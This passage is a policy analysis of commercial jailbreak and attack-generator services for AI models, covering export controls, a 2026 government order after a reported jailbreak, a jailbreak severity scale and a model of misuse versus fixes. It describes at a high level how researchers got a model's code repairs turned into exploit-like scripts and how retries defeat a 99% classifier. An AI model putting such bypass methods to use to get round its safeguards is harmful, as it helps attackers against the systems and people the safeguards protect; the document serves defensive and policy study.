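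Wassenaar's general exemption for retail software applies to products sold from stock "without restriction" that buyers can install without much help from the supplier. A seller that lets anybody buy its attack generator online might therefore qualify, while one that vets every customer might not, and so could face a heavier burden. National rules can differ from the Wassenaar text.

Hosting creates a bigger gap because BIS doesn't control services, and its guidance treats running a penetration test from an American server as outside the export rules. Gray Swan could attack a foreign client's chatbot from its own servers without exporting Shade. The case is slightly different when a foreign customer operates the hosted generator, because the results may contain controlled information. Just Security argues that when an American AI model produces controlled technical data for a user in China,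 the company that deployed the model should count as the exporter. By that argument, a company whose hosted generator taught foreign customers how to develop intrusion software could need a licence for the generator's answers, even though the generator itself never left the country.

A tool that falls outside the intrusion entry can still be subject to other controls. BIS controls much commercial penetration-testing software under older encryption rules. In June 2026, after reports of a jailbreak, the US government also used its export powers to order Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) describes the order as the first of its kind for an AI model.

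### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France have tried to deal with the hacking trade more broadly. In February 2024 they launched the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks among governments, companies and campaigners about commercial hacking tools and services. At a meeting in Paris in April 2025, more than 20 governments backed a code of practice for states, which is not legally binding.

Under the code, governments should keep their own use of hacking tools lawful and subject to oversight. They should also use export controls and other measures against irresponsible sellers, support victims, and consider a seller's conduct when they buy. They should leave room for legitimate security research and testing.

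The Pall Mall Process covers services as well as products, so a seller couldn't avoid it by keeping the software on its own servers. But it is about breaking into or interfering with computer systems, and it focuses mainly on spyware, hackers for hire and the trade in exploits. Its approach would suit a service that used prompt injection to steal data from other people's AI agents. It would fit a service that gets chatbots to write forbidden text much less well, and authorised testing of a customer's own system isn't what its code of practice is meant to stop.

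The advice on purchasing may be the easiest part to apply to attack generators. A government agency that hires a company to test its chatbot could require the company to check that every customer has permission to attack its target, and to keep records of those checks. The agency could put these conditions in the contract without first deciding whether a prompt is software.

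## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using it, and Anthropic shut it down for everyone. The department was responding to a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had reported. Because the order restricted the model and not the jailbreak, the government didn't have to decide whether a prompt was software.

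### From release to shutdown and back

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to secure software. The dates in the table come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Most of the details of the first few days come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

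| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Amazon calls officials about a jailbreak of Fable 5, and at least five other companies call that evening or the next morning |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, early evening | The export order arrives |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
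| 26 June | The Commerce Department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those on Anthropic's staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for Americans too. The partial restoration on 26 June restored only Mythos 5, and only for organisations named in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

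The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found the order's legal basis uncertain. One of the rules at issue concerns military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The government also had to treat the use of a hosted model as an export, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's usual approach to hosted services, because a user in Paris receives the model's answers but not its parameters or code.

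The government might reply that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. If a court accepted that access to a hosted model is an export, BIS might be able to restrict hosted attack generators as well. One company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before the controls ended.

### Why officials acted

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public explanation of the order. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that officials had asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the government issued the order reluctantly after Amodei refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

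Other officials spoke anonymously, including one who blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The article also reported that the workaround had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos, the more advanced model. It was reasonable to worry about those abilities, since Mythos was the first model to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's hacking test ranges, according to Fortune (2026). The National Security Agency reviewed Amazon's findings and believed it was possible to strip away Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

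Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* added another possible reason for the order. According to Nolan's summary of Semafor's reporting, the government suspected that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak, but its evidence was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access in their conversations.

A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company hadn't refused to fix anything and that officials gave no details in their first call. But both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to take the model down and that the company didn't do so until the order came.

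In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global (2026)). He said such assessments were the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The two statements are compatible, since strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw, but neither explains what risk the government had found by 12 June.

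Kessler also said that BIS hadn't needed other departments to review the letter, although they would review a licence application. In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, criticised the "ad hoc, transactional policymaking" behind the episode. He pointed out that BIS was allowing exports of advanced AI chips to China at the same time.

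### Did the jailbreak matter?

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers almost no added capability. It tested weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same software flaws that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

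Anthropic's first account did not mention the exploit. On the day of the order, its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentioned only "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities". The company said the government had given it only verbal evidence, so it may not yet have known exactly which findings had alarmed officials.

Katie Moussouris went further than Anthropic and argued that there had been no real jailbreak. She founded the security company Luta Security and had helped renegotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement's controls on intrusion software. Anthropic showed her the Amazon report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

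According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it, and the researchers then manually turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Moussouris argued that defenders do this every day when they find a flaw, fix it and test the fix. In her view, Anthropic couldn't remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software, and attackers would soon get the same ability from foreign and open-weight models.

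Willison (2026) agreed with her, and a group of security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. But Willison relied on her description of the report, which she acknowledged her colleagues hadn't read. Their support is good evidence that defenders value this ability, but we can't learn much from it about what Amazon found.

The best answer to Moussouris is that an ordinary request can still produce a dangerous output. A script that tests a fix often has to attempt the attack, so it may also work against a computer without the fix. Moussouris said the scripts "could be turned into proof of concept code" in several stages, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. Anthropic says it means to stop Fable 5 from generating exploits automatically, so by its own standard at least one of the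 outputs was a failure of the safeguards.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models also doesn't show what the technique could do with harder code. If the test code contains only flaws that a small model can find, a much stronger model can't do any better on it. The comparison therefore shows only that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little. Someone would have to try the technique on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic said the technique had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, and officials said it exposed all of them, but neither described such an experiment.

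That uncertainty justified urgent testing and perhaps a short pause, but it was a weak basis for cutting off every foreign user within about a day of Amazon's call, especially when other models that could produce the reported outputs were still on sale.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic returned Fable 5 to the market by training a new classifier to detect the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and the request goes to Opus 4.8.

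Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how many more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports that even before the shutdown, users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris replied to Anthropic that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She expected the burden to fall mainly on organisations that would never qualify for Mythos 5, and thought other American developers would tighten their safeguards to avoid similar orders.

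Opus 4.8 is an odd choice of replacement if the aim is to prevent the outputs in Amazon's report, because Anthropic had listed it among the models that could reproduce them. Unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards also block the request, a user blocked by the classifier might get much the same answer from the weaker model. The classifier can add more protection on harder code, where Fable 5 has abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. The government was right to worry if the technique exposed those abilities. Anthropic maintains that it never did, in which case the new classifier made honest users' work harder for very little extra security.

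The 99% figure is also little reassurance against an attack generator, which would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. At the 99.9% that CyberScoop reported, the chance would be about 10%. Both rates apply to the technique Amazon reported, and an attack generator would keep changing that technique. Anthropic says, however, that the answers that still get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

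### Anthropic's severity scale

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

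The score has four parts. The table's last column applies the scale to a case Anthropic doesn't discuss, in which someone builds a jailbreak into a tool and sells it.

| Part of the score | Low score | High score | Effect of selling the jailbreak in a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences | None at first |
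| Breadth | It works for a single software flaw | It works for many kinds of attack | None |
| Ease of weaponisation | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works almost at once, with little skill | Rises, because the tool does the prompting and retrying |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is public or very easy to find | Rises, and could reach the maximum if anybody can buy the tool |

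The four scores add up to a total that determines the level:

total = capability gain + breadth + ease of weaponisation + discoverability

A jailbreak with zero capability gain gets CJS-0, whatever its other scores. Reviewers can raise the final level if the total seems to understate the danger, but they can't lower it. In Anthropic's examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and a harmless exercise from common hacking tutorials gets CJS-0 (Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*).

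Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, logging software that a huge number of Java programs use. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could. The capability gain would have been large. Today, a jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing would have no capability gain and would get CJS-0, because attackers can already detect Log4Shell with any scanner.

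The other three scores for 2021 depend on details. If the technique found only Log4Shell, it would score zero for breadth. If a trusted researcher had found it and told only the developer, it would score zero for discoverability too. The total might then look modest for one of the worst software flaws ever found. Reviewers can raise the level in cases like this, and Anthropic lists a new critical flaw in widely used software as one reason to do so.

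If the researcher had instead sold the jailbreak in 2021 as part of an attack generator, the first two scores would have stayed the same, because the model would have been no better at finding flaws. The third score would have been higher because the buyer wouldn't have needed any skill at prompting, and the fourth would have been higher because the buyer could have got the jailbreak by paying for it. Selling the Log4Shell jailbreak today would not change the result, because its capability gain is zero.

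Discoverability is harder to score when a seller hosts the tool. Anthropic asks how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, but customers of a hosted generator may get the model's harmful answers without seeing the jailbreak that produced them. Counting everyone who can use the jailbreak would make more sense. Attack generators also make unpublished jailbreaks easier to find. If a popular free tool can find one in an hour, it should be scored as practically public.

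Based on Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that took Fable 5 offline worldwide would probably be scored CJS-0. The government would presumably have scored it higher, because it believed the technique unlocked much more than Amazon's report demonstrated. Using the scale would resolve that dispute only if scorers tested the most dangerous tasks a jailbreak might unlock as well as the examples in the report.

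### Criticism and later versions

The scale borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* warned that companies had misused CVSS by fixing flaws in order of their scores, without checking whether attackers were exploiting them or could reach the affected systems. Companies could make the same mistake with Anthropic's scale, because a given jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot.

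Resilient Cyber also questioned whether AI developers should run a scale that grades failures in their own products. It suggested that a body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit, run it instead. OWASP is developing a broader scoring system for AI flaws, and Resilient Cyber's author disclosed being one of its founding members.

CNAS proposed a different test a few days before Anthropic published its draft outline. One of the CNAS test's four measures is whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, over a whole conversation or throughout a long task by an agent. Anthropic's draft does not score this separately, although it matters a great deal for agents.

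In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system modelled on CVSS. The system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A shared system should help companies and governments compare findings, but it doesn't answer Resilient Cyber's objection, because developers would still set the standard for their own products.

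### Would testers still report what they find?

Amazon had mixed interests when it called the government. It is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude through its cloud, but it also develops competing models. It isn't clear whether Amazon tested Fable 5 on its own initiative, although one unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback.

The order gives some people a stronger reason to report jailbreaks to the government. A researcher whom a developer ignores now knows that officials may act within a day. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, reported in December that a researcher had complained that Anthropic didn't respond to a report of a jailbreak that still worked. That is one person's account, but someone in that position might well be tempted to call the government next time. Rival companies have an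 even stronger incentive, since a report could remove a competitor's best product from the market. Their findings may be accurate, but they would gain by exaggerating the danger and by not giving the developer time to fix the jailbreak.

The order has the opposite effect on testers who depend on the model or its developer. A bank that already had reasons to keep a jailbreak quiet now has another, because reporting it could lead to a shutdown that takes its own chatbot offline. Gray Swan could lose business from model developers if they feared that its findings might reach officials before they could respond.

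Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could also discourage developers from being transparent with the government. Kessler seemed to expect fear to make them more open. He told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they ignored the government's voluntary process for sharing models before release. Anthropic did promise to give officials earlier access to its most capable models, notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks and monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

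Another danger is that developers will block fewer requests if they expect a shutdown whenever someone gets past a precaution. Anthropic says that Amazon's technique got past a precaution that blocked work unlikely to be dangerous. If Fable 5 had been allowed to review code for simple flaws, most of what Amazon reported wouldn't have counted as a jailbreak.

Reporting a jailbreak doesn't have to be this risky. The UK AI Security Institute developed one for Fable 5 within hours and extended it to agentic tasks within days, according to CNAS. Anthropic published this in the document describing the model and went ahead with the release. The institute was testing by arrangement with Anthropic, and everyone involved expected it to find something.

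CNAS wants the US government to set up a permanent process for handling jailbreaks that others report. CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge how serious it was. The response could then range from a simple fix to cutting off public access. The comparison needn't take long, since Anthropic had already checked some publicly available models by the evening of the order. Testers would have less reason to withhold findings if they knew officials would do this work before deciding whether to cut off access.

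## Do these services help attackers or defenders more?

The main public benefit of selling attack generators is that developers can fix the jailbreaks testers report, and this benefit is lost when testers keep jailbreaks secret. The main harm is that some people will use the same software for real attacks. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on how many people misuse the software, how much it helps them and how many attacks the fixes prevent.

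### A formula for the net effect

Suppose N people want to misuse AI models. Without the attack generator, each succeeds at rate s by other means, so there are Ns successes.

A company then puts the generator on sale. Honest customers find weaknesses, developers fix some of them, and the fixes remove a share d of the successes. But L of the misusers also get the generator, and they succeed at rate t even after the fixes. The other N − L misusers succeed at rate s(1 − d). Subtracting the original Ns successes from the new total gives:

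change in successes = L(t − s(1 − d)) − Nsd

If the result is positive, the generator has helped attackers more than defenders.

As an invented example, let N = 1,000, s = 0.2, d = 0.3 and t = 0.6. Without the generator there are 200 successes, and the fixes would prevent 60 of them. Each misuser who gets the generator has a 60% chance of success instead of 14%, which adds 0.46 successes on average. Since 60 / 0.46 is about 130, the generator does net harm once more than about 130 misusers have it.

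The table changes one invented number at a time.

| Change to the example | Break-even number of misusers with the generator | Change in successes if 100 misusers have it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 130 | −14 |
| N = 2,000 | 261 | −74 |
| s = 0.1 | 57 | +23 |
| s = 0.4 | 375 | −88 |
| d = 0 | 0 | +40 |
| d = 0.1 | 48 | +22 |
| d = 0.6 | 231 | −68 |
| t = 0.3 | 375 | −44 |
| t = 0.9 | 79 | +16 |

If nobody fixes anything (d = 0), a generator that helps misusers at all can only add harm. If misusers already often succeed without the generator (s = 0.4), it does less harm, because they gain less from it and there are more successes for the fixes to prevent. If t is no higher than s(1 − d), the generator does no net harm, however many misusers get it.

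The formula assumes that the generator attracts no new misusers. A person who would never have tried without it adds 0.6 successes rather than 0.46, so 100 such people would cancel out all the fixes in the example. The formula also counts every success equally, although help with a chemical weapon matters far more than an insulting poem. Finally, it leaves out timing. If misusers get the generator in January and the fixes arrive in July, the average d for the year is 0.15, and the break-even point falls from 130 to about 70.

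### What misusers can do without a generator

The best recent evidence on s comes from Scale AI, a company that red-teams models for developers, businesses and governments. In September 2026, it gave six models 1,849 requests for help with cyberattacks, which people had written using 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. Another model judged whether each answer was offensive in purpose and specific enough to act on (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026, *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*).

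The leading open-weight model gave such an answer to 44% of the requests. Every closed frontier model did so for less than 16%, and the two best did so for less than 1%. A misuser doesn't have to attack the two best models, so the 44% is a better guide to s than the 1%. Someone who only wants attack code can ask the open-weight model and may never need a jailbreak.

But 44% isn't an estimate of s, because an answer doesn't always lead to a successful attack. The code may not work, or the user may not know how to deploy it. Oathout and colleagues suggest judging an answer by what the user would still have to supply. Somebody who gets working code only has to find a target, while somebody who gets an explanation also has to write the code. Published success rates would be much more useful if they were broken down this way.

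The open-weight model is also a good substitute only if its answers are about as useful as those of the closed model it would replace. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that freely available models had closed the gap. Anthropic's September tests partly support Uren, since the open-weight GLM-5.3 built nearly as many working exploits for a browser flaw as Claude Mythos Preview did. But Mythos Preview was five months old by then, so jailbreaking the newest closed model may still give a misuser a real capability lead for a few months.

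Anthropic made a similar argument about alternatives when it took the test Amazon had run on Fable 5 and repeated it on weaker models. Attack generators also have substitutes, since Hagendorff and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary reasoning models can act as attackers.

Prompt injection is different because the attacker has to get past a particular agent's safeguards. A thief who wants the emails that a company's AI agent can read can't get them from an open-weight model, though such a model can help write the injection. So s is probably lower for this kind of attack, and a good generator would add more.

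### How much do the fixes prevent?

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that contestants in the company's first Arena competition, in September 2024, could jailbreak models from every developer fairly easily. They often broke open models from Chinese labs within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day. Fredrikson says developers have since made their models substantially more robust.

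Testing plausibly contributed, since developers pay for Gray Swan's tests and presumably use the results. But Fredrikson sells those tests and gave no figures for how long the same attacks take now. Developers also improved their models in other ways over those two years, and d should include only the improvements that wouldn't have happened without the testing.

A before-and-after comparison would help. The developer would run a fixed set of attacks, repair the model, and then run both the old attacks and new ones of the same kind. Developers seldom publish such comparisons. The closest public result may be the one for Anthropic's Fable 5 classifier, which blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that Amazon reported, but Anthropic didn't publish a comparable rate from before the repair.

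A fix that blocks a jailbreak technique 99% of the time may still prevent only a small share of successful misuse. If the technique accounts for 5% of all successful misuse, the fix prevents just under 5%, and less if some misusers switch to another technique. Fixes by customers, such as a bank's filter on its own chatbot, have an even narrower effect.

Conventional software offers better data on whether giving defenders a powerful attack tool reduces attacks. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave large American organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in their own and open-source software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these organisations with Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The Glasswing firms more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the Chinese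 firms, and they took no longer to fix flaws that others reported.

Both before and after the launch, the firms disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms were disclosing many more flaws that attackers weren't using.

This is a reason not to measure d by counting repairs. A seller could truthfully report that its customers had fixed twice as many jailbreaks, even though misusers still succeeded as often as before. But the result doesn't show that the extra repairs were useless, because attackers might have found some of those flaws a year later. Mosk also studied too few exploited flaws to detect a moderate change in either direction.

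Restricted access also shifted some outside researchers' attention to other companies' software. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who look for software flaws. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many as before in the code of other non-Chinese companies. Part of the 57% drop may continue an earlier decline. Still, a similar shift could happen with AI models. If model developers' own generators find most of the easy jailbreaks, outside testers may move to models that get less attention, where a fix might prevent more misuse.

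### How many misusers get hold of the tools?

The clearest recent warning is *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026. It describes a marked rise since September in attacks that use "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs originally designed for red teaming that let AI agents break into networks. Attackers run them on cheap open models or on access they buy from illegal resellers.

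The NCSC named six frameworks and said Artex was getting the most attention. Martin (2026) added in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Artex was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission, and that the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it.

These frameworks attack computer networks, not AI models, so the NCSC's findings don't give a value of L for jailbreak tools. But the findings show how quickly attackers can adopt software made for testers. This can happen even when the seller vets its buyers, as it did with Cobalt Strike, which turned up in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021.

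The NCSC says the frameworks provide "no new capability" that a typical attacker couldn't get, but also credits them with "an uplift in capability". The uplift probably comes from doing familiar things faster, more thoroughly and more cheaply. An attacker who can try every door may succeed more often than one who gives up after ten, even if both know the same tricks. A jailbreak generator could likewise raise t above s just by retrying. Repeated attempts also make the frameworks easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future ones may be stealthier.

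Price probably affects L as well. *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (2017) studied a Russian cybercrime market where exploits cost between $150 and $8,000. Attackers were more likely to use the exploits that traders discussed most, and high prices limited large-scale use. Price limits the use of jailbreak services much less, since Kriminal is cheap and Promptfoo's basic edition is free.

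We can't judge L from user numbers unless we also know N. More than 350,000 developers have used Promptfoo. If one in 1,000 of them misused it, L would be 350. Using the other numbers from the invented example, 350 would be far too many if there were 1,000 misusers in the world, but if there were 10,000, it would be well below the break-even point of about 1,300.

### Does publishing an exploit lead to more attacks?

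Software researchers have studied a similar question for about 20 years. They compare attacks before and after someone discloses a flaw, or compare flaws with public exploit code to those without it.

*Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) used 14 decoy computers to count attacks on 328 flaws over nine weeks between November 2002 and December 2003. Attacks tended to jump when a patch revealed a flaw that had been secret, then gradually declined, so even a patch can help attackers find a flaw. But the estimates rest on a small sample, because attackers targeted only 44 of the 328 flaws.

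Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007), in *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, studied Metasploit, which is closer to an attack generator. They ran its exploits in a laboratory to learn what traces they left, then looked for the same traces in four years of data from about 50 decoy systems in 30 countries. Attacks peaked the day after Metasploit added an exploit and were over within a day or two. The researchers concluded that a small, determined group was trying new exploits almost immediately. They had expected unskilled attackers to pick up the exploits gradually as word spread.

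Their method partly caused this result. To separate Metasploit traffic from other traffic, they first discarded any pattern whose busiest day wasn't within five days of the exploit's release. This filter guarantees a peak near the release, but it doesn't explain why the peak was so short. It would also have removed exploits that became popular months later.

In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015), Mitra and Ransbotham compared security flaws disclosed fully to the public with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. According to Bhattacharya's summary, they used alerts from a security provider's client firms in 2006 and 2007. Full disclosure led to earlier attacks and attacks on more firms, but it didn't change the total number of attacks.

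More recent data suggest a larger effect. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7* (2021) covered flaws listed between 2017 and 2020, using data from nearly 500 organisations. When exploit code came out before the patch, attacks started an average of 98 days earlier. Defenders didn't seem to fix those flaws any faster, taking 63 days on average compared with 53 for others. Among flaws that attackers exploited, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much attack activity.

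The institute's figures also imply that attackers exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and under 3% of the rest. Publishing code may not account for all of this sevenfold or eightfold difference, because researchers and criminals are both drawn to serious flaws in popular software. Help Net Security's *When exploit code precedes a patch, attackers gain a massive head start* reported that about two-thirds of the exploitation observed in the study had no known public code, although many of those attacks didn't need any.

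Mosk provides some evidence on the other side. Public exploit code for the Glasswing firms' flaws rose by about two-thirds relative to other large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures, but he detected no increase in the number of flaws exploited. Extra exploit code may do little harm if it targets flaws that few attackers care about.

Bad dates make all of this harder to study. For *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026) gathered public records on 3,758 flaws that attackers had reportedly exploited. At first, 40% of their dates for the start of exploitation were actually the dates when someone published an exploit. They corrected the error, but a researcher who missed it would have concluded that attacks begin as soon as exploit code appears.

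The studies agree most that attackers tend to act sooner when they get more information, but disagree about whether the total number of attacks rises. For an attack generator, an earlier start is harmful mainly because misusers can use the generator before the fixes arrive, as in the example where d fell to 0.15. Defenders of conventional software also have less time than they used to. According to *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026), the median gap between the listing of a flaw and the first exploit on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell from six days in 2023 and 2024 to one day in 2025.

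A burst of misuse from an attack generator might also last longer than those that followed new Metasploit exploits, because the generator can keep producing new jailbreaks after the model's developer fixes the old ones.

### Are AI flaws harder to fix?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that openness helps defenders in AI as it often does in software. They were responding to a debate about GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI released in stages because it feared misuse. Some researchers had argued for releasing such models quickly, borrowing arguments for disclosing software flaws.

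Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They argued that the weaknesses AI misuse exploits are often harder to fix after publication than software flaws. A software company can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and computers install it automatically. AI misuse often exploits social habits instead, as when criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. Nobody can patch the habit of recognising people by their voices, and people would lose something useful by giving it up.

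Two of the paper's questions apply directly to jailbreaks, although it wasn't about them and they exploit a weakness in a model rather than in society. The first is whether the weakness is built into the system's foundations or a fairly superficial change would remove it. The second is whether somebody can impose the repair centrally or many people have to act.

Later evidence is more encouraging than their general argument suggests, at least for jailbreaks of hosted models, which developers can fix centrally. The two best models in Scale AI's test gave harmful answers to under 1% of the requests, and Fredrikson's account suggests that the leading models used to have much weaker defenses. Developers can clearly make some kinds of misuse much harder.

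Prompt injection fits the pessimistic view better, because mixing instructions with data is nearly fundamental to how language models work. In Gray Swan's benchmark, repeated attempts often succeeded even against Claude Opus 4.5. Open-weight models are even worse for defenders, because nobody can push a fix to every copy.

Software has also proved harder to repair than the comparison assumes. Cyentia Institute found that organisations fixed half of the flaws in their Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took roughly 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP products. Attackers evidently still have plenty of old flaws to use, since the NCSC says that none of the weaknesses they have been exploiting with the new frameworks are novel. On 3 November, three weeks before the NCSC warned about those frameworks, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the surge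 in newly found flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

Shevlane and Dafoe were right that AI researchers couldn't simply copy the rules for software, but the distinction between AI and software is too broad. A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot may be easier to contain than a flaw in a factory's old server. Their argument about society still applies once a jailbreak has worked, because a developer can block the next request for a phishing email but can't stop people from trusting the one the model has already written.

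Shevlane and Dafoe expected published knowledge to help people in a "Goldilocks zone", who have enough skill to apply it but not enough to discover it themselves. An easy-to-use attack generator extends this zone to people with very little skill. Reasoning models shrink it at the high-skill end, because fewer people now need to buy a generator. How much a generator helps therefore varies a lot between misusers, and the harm depends on which of them get it as well as how many.

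They also reject a common excuse for publishing, that somebody else will soon do it anyway. They want researchers to ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This weakens the argument that vetting one tool's users is pointless while other tools are free. If ten tools work equally well, removing one leaves misusers no worse off, but removing all ten could lower s. That would also end the honest testing that depends on those tools, so a rule for the whole field would still have to pass the test in the formula.

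### What nobody has measured

No one has published measurements of N, L or d for any attack generator. Researchers have measured how often models give harmful answers, but not s or t, the rates at which misusers achieve what they want. An attack success rate of 60% against a list of requests doesn't mean that 60% of the tool's buyers will defraud someone.

Companies could supply some of the missing data without revealing any attacks:

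- Sellers could publish how many accounts they closed for attacking systems without permission, which would give a lower limit for L.
- Model developers could count the attacks that they trace to well-known generators and estimate how many came from authorised tests.
- Developers could publish success rates before and after each major repair, using new attacks as well as the ones they had trained the model to resist.

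In the meantime, the formula gives some guidance. A service like Kriminal has d close to zero, because its customers aren't testing anything. It can only add harm, though perhaps not much, since many of its customers could use an open-weight model instead. Gray Swan's work for model developers probably helps defenders more than attackers, because the results go straight to people who can repair the model, and few misusers are likely to get the attacks unless someone steals them.

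Promptfoo is harder to judge. Anyone can download it, but most of what it offers is probably available elsewhere, so even a modest number of fixes could outweigh the misuse it adds. The number of fixes depends on what customers do with their results. A bank that finds a jailbreak and protects only its own chatbot does little for anyone else, but if it also tells the model's developer, the developer can protect everyone who uses the model without the tool reaching any more misusers.
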